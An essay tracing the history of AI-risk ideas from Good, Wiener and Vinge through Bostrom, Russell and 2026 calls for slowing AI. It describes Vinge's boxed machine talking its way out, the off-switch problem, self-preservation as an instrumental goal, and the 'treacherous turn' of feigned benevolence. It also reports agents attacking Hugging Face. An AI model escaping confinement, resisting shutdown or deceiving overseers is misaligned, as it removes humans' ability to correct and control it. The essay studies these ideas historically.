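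A month earlier, 1,171 researchers and managers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had signed an open letter asking the US government to join international efforts to control the pace of AI development. 444's *Kutatók kérik, hogy lassítsák a mesterséges intelligencia fejlesztését, mielőtt baj lesz* (2026), a Hungarian news report, sets out their reasons. They expected AI systems to soon be able to improve themselves without human help. They said it was hard to judge how much this would speed up progress, but there was a real danger that it would become too fast for people to understand or control. They also said that the laws and technical tools to deal with this did not exist, and that competition would stop companies and governments from slowing down on their own.

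McCarthy and the signatories both argued from how little people knew, but they drew opposite conclusions. McCarthy thought policy should wait because he expected people to gain the knowledge they needed as the machines arrived. The signatories feared that the machines were arriving before people understood enough, so they wanted to slow development until people did.

The signatories may be wrong about how soon this will happen. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that AI's contribution to AI research was still too small to keep progress accelerating by itself. But international rules take years to negotiate, so even a moderate chance that the signatories are right is a reason to start now.

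In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they move, and that countries cooperate too. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, so this was probably the easiest of the three steps to promise. But they could be given the job of noticing when the situation has changed, which no one in the Serbelloni group had.

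Slowing down is hard because each company wants the others to do it too. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wrote that Demis Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange this themselves, and called on governments to agree on a moratorium.

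President Trump responded to the growing alarm by saying "It's going to be fine." Some members of the public objected to the focus on future disaster because AI was already harming people. In *AI isn’t the only danger to humanity that companies should rein in* (2026), a collection of readers' letters in the Los Angeles Times, Michael Smallberg argued that AI was unlikely to kill everyone within ten years but was already killing some people. He mentioned data-centre pollution and chatbots that encourage suicide, and he wanted AI companies to face civil and criminal liability. In Prospect's *Letters* (2026), Jasleen Chaggar of the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wrote that talk of doomsday distracts people from shoppers whom facial recognition falsely identifies as thieves, and from benefit claimants who lose housing payments because a program rates them as likely to commit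 fraud.

These objections are close to Weizenbaum's, since both writers wanted someone to answer for what the machines do. Liability would probably make companies more careful about harms that a court can deal with afterwards. It would do much less to prevent a disaster that the company could never pay for, or that left nobody to sue. Governments therefore need other rules for the largest risks, but they should not neglect the smaller ones. Some measures would help with both. The audits that the Serbelloni group suggested in 1972, for example, could find a program that treats benefit claimants unfairly as well as one that is getting out of control.

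At the end of September the heads of the largest AI companies met Trump at the White House and promised safeguards in a "morally binding" text. The following week about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, declared that voluntary commitments were not enough, as ekriti.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reported. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a public record of serious incidents. They also wanted companies to keep the most advanced systems disconnected from outside networks at first.

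This proposal is more specific than Good's association, partly because the scientists have real incidents to learn from, while Good wanted people to discuss the safeguards before there was anything to contain. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

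## How the early ideas reached the later risk debate

The scientists who called for an international safety body in October 2026 wanted something like the association Good had proposed in 1970, but they did not necessarily get the idea from him. A later idea can resemble an earlier one for at least three reasons. The later writer may cite the earlier work. The idea may pass from person to person through a friendship, a lecture or a mailing list, sometimes without being cited. Or someone may reinvent it independently, without knowing that anyone had it before.

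Reinvention is the hardest to establish, because the main evidence for it is the lack of any known citation or contact. A missing citation is stronger evidence when writers usually cite what they know. Suppose there is an even chance that a writer knew an old paper, and that writers who know such a paper cite it 80% of the time. If this writer does not cite it, the chance that they knew it falls to about 17%. On a mailing list, where people might cite only 20% of what they have read, it falls only to about 44%.

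### From Good to Vinge

Good's famous 1965 paragraph drew on earlier ideas. According to Barrat, Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park. Good acknowledged another influence in the paper, remarking that it was curious how seldom people made his point "outside of science fiction".

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, then did the most to pass on Good's idea. He spoke about superhuman intelligence at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted Good's paragraph but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He thought Good's machine would be no more a tool of humanity than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair about the paragraph but less so about Good, who had mentioned extermination in 1959.

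Good's machine had to be "docile enough" to explain how to control it, but Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a machine docile. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a five-minute conversation among the guards would feel like about nine and a half years. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would let it escape. He also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them.

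The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Vinge was answering, thought people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Extra time to think does not give a confined machine new information, so one that knows nothing about its guards may never work out how to persuade them to let it out. But to get useful advice, people have to tell the machine a good deal about the world. Cade had described a similar dilemma in 1966, when he wrote that a government would have to choose between a badly informed machine and one it could not control.

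Vinge also thought, like Cade, that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. He gave no source for this argument, so he may have thought of it himself. He did mention a fictional ban on machines "in the likeness of the human mind", which comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). In the novel's distant past, people fought a "Butlerian Jihad" against thinking machines. The name probably refers to Samuel Butler, in which case his half-joking call to war reached Vinge through the novel.

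Vinge took the word "singularity" from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with von Neumann. He noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He based his dates for it mainly on the steady growth of computing power, citing Moravec, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

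Vinge also attributed to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. In his list of references, he asked for help finding the source. He only remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s, so its attribution to Good rests on his memory.

### The mailing list and the institutes

In the 1990s a group of technological optimists called the Extropians discussed such ideas on an internet mailing list. They hoped to end disease, ageing and death, and they wanted people to build superintelligent machines to help. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* appeared in the proceedings of the group's first conference, in 1994, which shows that the group had contact with the earlier generation.

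Bostrom joined the list in 1996, according to Khatchadourian, and Yudkowsky was also a member. Yudkowsky has said he first came across the idea of a singularity as a teenager, in a collection of Vinge's stories. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits the list with many ideas that the two men later developed in public. But the early subscribers agreed to keep their discussions private, and the public archive starts in about 1996, so historians cannot check who first said what in the list's first five years, or which early authors the members were reading.

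Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Burden and colleagues point out that the institute first meant to build a safe superintelligence and only later focused on the dangers of AI built by others. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) begins with Good's 1965 paper and names Vinge among those who later called the same idea the singularity. Its references do not include Wiener or Turing, and it cites the Dartmouth proposal only as an example of how badly people underestimated the difficulty of AI.

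Chalmers used the same paragraph by Good for his philosophical reconstruction that year. Bostrom (2014) also quoted it in *Superintelligence* and called Vinge's essay "seminal", but he avoided the word "singularity" because it had picked up too many utopian associations. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one aim of *Superintelligence* was to draw attention to what would happen if AI research succeeded in its "original ambition".

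This chain of citations mostly bypassed the AI profession. The participants in the 1972 conference received Good's paper from Michie but did little with it. Khatchadourian suggests that AI researchers left the subject to outsiders when they gave up trying to build a complete mind and worked on separate abilities such as vision and speech.

The idea of an intelligence explosion returned to the profession partly through Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a friend of Good's who became president of the main association of AI researchers in 2007. He was struck that people outside the field were studying Good's paper like a "Bible". In 2009 he brought researchers together at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of AI. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and some worried that the transhumanists, who wanted technology to transform human beings, had created a false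 sense of urgency. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term effects, took the idea more seriously and was unwilling to say that people were 99% certain to be safe for fifty years.

### What later writers left out

Barrat noticed that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always leave out its condition that the machine be docile, as well as the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. Six prominent works show how far Barrat is right.

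| Work | Keeps the proviso? | Keeps the sentence on survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | No | No |
| Chalmers, 2010 | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | No |
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | Yes | No |
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No |

Six works are a small sample, but they suggest that Barrat is right about Good's opening sentence on survival and exaggerates about the proviso. The paragraph sounds like an unconditional promise without the proviso. If the opening sentence is left out, readers see that Good recognised a danger, but not that he thought people needed the machine anyway, or how far he had changed his mind by 1998.

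Later writers had understandable reasons to cut the sentence. Good barely defended it, and he wrote it during the Cold War, which was over by the time Vinge quoted him. His own abstract opens instead with the machine that could design better machines, then moves straight to his theory of the brain, which later writers on risk also dropped.

Many writers also separated the hopes from the warnings. Within a few pages of his 1962 essay, Good had discussed unemployment, world government, the end of disease and a machine that designs its successor. Yudkowsky and colleagues still discussed hopes and warnings together. They expected a machine cleverer than people to help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and they argued that these benefits would make a worldwide ban hard to enforce. Amodei later put most of his hopes in one essay and most of his warnings in another. A reader of only one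 essay cannot judge how much danger the benefits would justify.

### Joy's essay and a common name

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought Moravec's forecast to a wide audience in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. He wrote that a conversation with Kurzweil had started him worrying and that he had then read Moravec's latest book. Joy accepted that robots might displace people, but he thought this would be a disaster. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work on robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because all three could produce things that copy themselves.

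Butler had made a similar demand in 1863, and his influence on Joy is partly documented. Joy quoted *Darwin Among the Machines*, a 1997 history by George Dyson, who took the title from Butler's letter.

In 2002 Bostrom grouped such fears under the name "existential risks." His paper listed badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and a repressive world government. Earlier writers had feared most of these separately. Dubarle had described a world state run with the help of a machine, Wiener a machine that starts a nuclear war, and Good extermination by machines. Bostrom could have included a repressive world government without having read Dubarle, since anyone making a long list of possible disasters would probably include a world dictatorship.

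A common name made it easier to compare the dangers. A foundation with $10 million to spend can ask whether watching for asteroids or studying AI would reduce the total risk more. New organisations took up the subject, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

The term "existential risk" also excluded some earlier concerns. Wiener's "factory without employees" and Weizenbaum's judge who blames the computer could do great harm, but people would probably recover from both. Neither counts as an existential risk unless the damage is permanent and drastic. Someone who works only on existential risks can therefore leave out many of the early critics' worries without deciding that they are unimportant.

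Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one that threatened to destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Moravec's robots would be intelligent and come from Earth, so if they replaced humanity and flourished, it is not clear that this definition would count the outcome as a catastrophe.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the best-known public statement of the danger. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't mention any early author or explain how AI could cause extinction. Its focus on extinction comes from the debate that Bostrom had helped to organise.

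The comparison with nuclear war also reverses Good's 1965 view. The nuclear arms race was probably one of his reasons for thinking people needed the machine, while the signatories listed AI and nuclear war together as dangers. Because the statement was so short, people who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction could all sign it, but it gave governments little idea of what to do.

### Wiener by way of Russell

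Wiener's warning reached today's readers by a different route, largely through the writings of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, including *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Russell teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. He began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, the year before Bostrom's book came out.

In the 2019 article, Russell cited the early authors mainly to answer critics who said that people who fear AI do not understand it. He replied that nobody could say this of Good, Minsky, Turing or Wiener. This answers the charge of ignorance well, but it does not show that the four men were right. They also disagreed among themselves. Turing joked about machines taking control, while Wiener warned that machines might start a nuclear war.

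Russell has made more substantial use of Wiener elsewhere. In 2016 he and colleagues led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell opened a technical paper with Wiener's advice about "the purpose put into the machine". The paper describes a game played by a person and a robot. Both score points according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it by watching. In 2019 Russell used the phrase again as the title of an essay in *Possible Minds*, a book in which scientists and other writers responded to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

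Russell also changed Wiener's advice, which was to make sure of a machine's purpose before starting it. Russell thinks people cannot state that purpose completely and correctly, so he wants machines that remain uncertain about it. This partly answers Minsky's 1984 objection that people do not know exactly what they want.

Uncertainty about whether its plan will help could make a machine easier to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of helping its owner by 10 points and a 30% chance of harming her by 10. If it goes ahead, the average result is 4 points. If it lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 7, because she prevents the harm. A robot that was certain the plan would help would expect 10 points either way and have no reason to wait for her. The advantage depends on the owner recognising a bad plan, which is harder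 if the robot is much cleverer than she is.

Wiener asked what purpose people put into a machine and who owns the machine. His question about purpose became a research programme, but his letter to Reuther about wages and unions did not. Even a robot that learned its owner's wishes perfectly could put the owner's employees out of work.

### Good's forgotten paper

Good's 1970 paper, in which he proposed the association, seems to have had almost no influence on the later debate. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite it in a chapter on the intelligence explosion. A reader at the time thought their chapter would be the first published work to cite the paper for what Good wrote about superintelligence.

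This was an informal remark in an online discussion, and a full search of citation records might prove it wrong, but the available evidence is consistent with it. The institute's 2010 paper cites Good's 1965 paper but not his 1970 one, and Lukasiewicz echoed the opening of the 1965 paper when he wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1974. The 1970 paper did attract some attention, but that was because Good had let slip details of his secret wartime work with Turing.

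Later writers therefore probably worked out the off-switch problem again. Good had described how a machine might keep itself running, but not why it would do so. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, because a machine that is switched off cannot achieve its goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues added in 2010 that a dangerous machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to resist. The later argument for self-preservation is better than the original because it does not require the machine to fear death or want power.

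The evidence does not completely rule out influence. In his 1951 broadcast, Turing had raised the possibility of turning off the power, and Vinge's essay dealt with keeping machines confined. Good lived until 2009 and had friends in the field, so someone could have heard his point about the off switch without seeing the paper.

Fiction makes it still harder to trace where ideas came from. Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that fakes its own death and secretly gains power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists it as an early example of what Bostrom later called a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to. But Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he disliked stories that merely present "wow" ideas, and there is no sign that he got this one from Ryan. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) thought Bostrom's book was much closer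 to science fiction than to technology or philosophy, which may describe how the book reads but does not identify a source for its arguments.

Later writers on AI risk may have missed few ideas by neglecting the old papers. Muehlhauser read them partly for the remote chance of finding a good idea he had not seen elsewhere, and said he found none. But he was looking for ideas about catastrophe, so his search is weak evidence about other proposals, such as Albus's public investment fund. The neglect may also have delayed the debate, since Yudkowsky founded his institute twenty years after Good's deadline for discussing the safeguards.

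### Disagreements about the history

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI mostly never considered machines cleverer than people, and that they gave "no lip service" to safety. He listed exceptions in an endnote, including Wiener, Good and Minsky. His claim is roughly right about what the field published, since the great majority of early papers did not discuss these subjects. But it understates how many researchers were concerned, since nearly half of those who answered Michie's question on takeover saw a serious risk. Lepore started from almost the opposite of Bostrom's picture when she asked why nobody had listened to the early warnings.

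Muehlhauser also found in compiling his timeline that the ideas grew gradually as they "passed from mind to mind" over many decades, rather than being invented by a few great men. But the timeline mostly gives dates and quotations, which show that one person wrote before another, not that the second had read the first. Some of the people listed probably had the same idea independently.

A reader objected that Muehlhauser had picked out the believers and ignored the many qualified people who were sceptical. Others replied that the timeline ended in 1993 and asked who had criticised these ideas before then. The objector answered that people seldom argue against an idea until it becomes popular. But these ideas did have early critics, including Samuel and the computer scientists who dismissed them in *Life* in 1970.

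The objection matters because Muehlhauser hoped the history would show how often people reach these conclusions independently. A list of twenty people who concluded that machines might take over would not show how many people had thought seriously about the question. Twenty would be a majority of thirty people but only 1% of two thousand.

Historians also disagree about what kind of tradition this is. Burden and colleagues describe speculation maturing into an academic discipline as writers in the 2000s began to use decision theory and later researchers ran experiments. They think it was reasonable for the astronomer Martin Rees to place Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", because the early ideas lacked a formal framework and evidence.

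Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, gave a much more hostile account in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). They argue that transhumanism, Extropianism, longtermism and four related movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity through selective breeding. In their view, these movements inspired the people who promise a utopia through AI and those who warn of extinction, and both groups have encouraged companies to pursue machines that can do everything. They recommend instead building systems that have defined tasks and that engineers can test properly.

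Bostrom joined the Extropians' list and then co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which is strong evidence that he had contact with the early ideas. There are also traces of them in the texts. Good mentioned specially bred geniuses in 1962, and Bostrom's 2002 list of risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less talented people might have more children. Bostrom thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it had much effect.

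This history does not show that the warnings are wrong. Whether Omohundro's argument about self-preservation is sound, for example, does not depend on what the people who repeat it believe about eugenics. The debate also draws on Wiener's worries about workers, war and badly chosen purposes. Russell took his central problem from Wiener. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case if they are explaining why so much money and talent went into general-purpose machines, because people's beliefs can explain what they fund even when their arguments are good.

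In *More Everything Forever* (2025), another critical account, the science writer and trained astrophysicist Adam Becker treats superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space as parts of a single belief that technology will save humanity. That describes the Extropians well, but it fits the signatories of the 2023 statement less well, since many of them had spent their careers on ordinary AI research and had no connection with the mailing list.

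Powell objects that concern about future human-level machines draws attention away from the harms that computers are already doing. The 1972 conference gives her claim mixed support. Its participants worried about surveillance as well as loss of control, but they took no joint action on either.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Powell's objection. It does not settle whether legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem when they take up the other.
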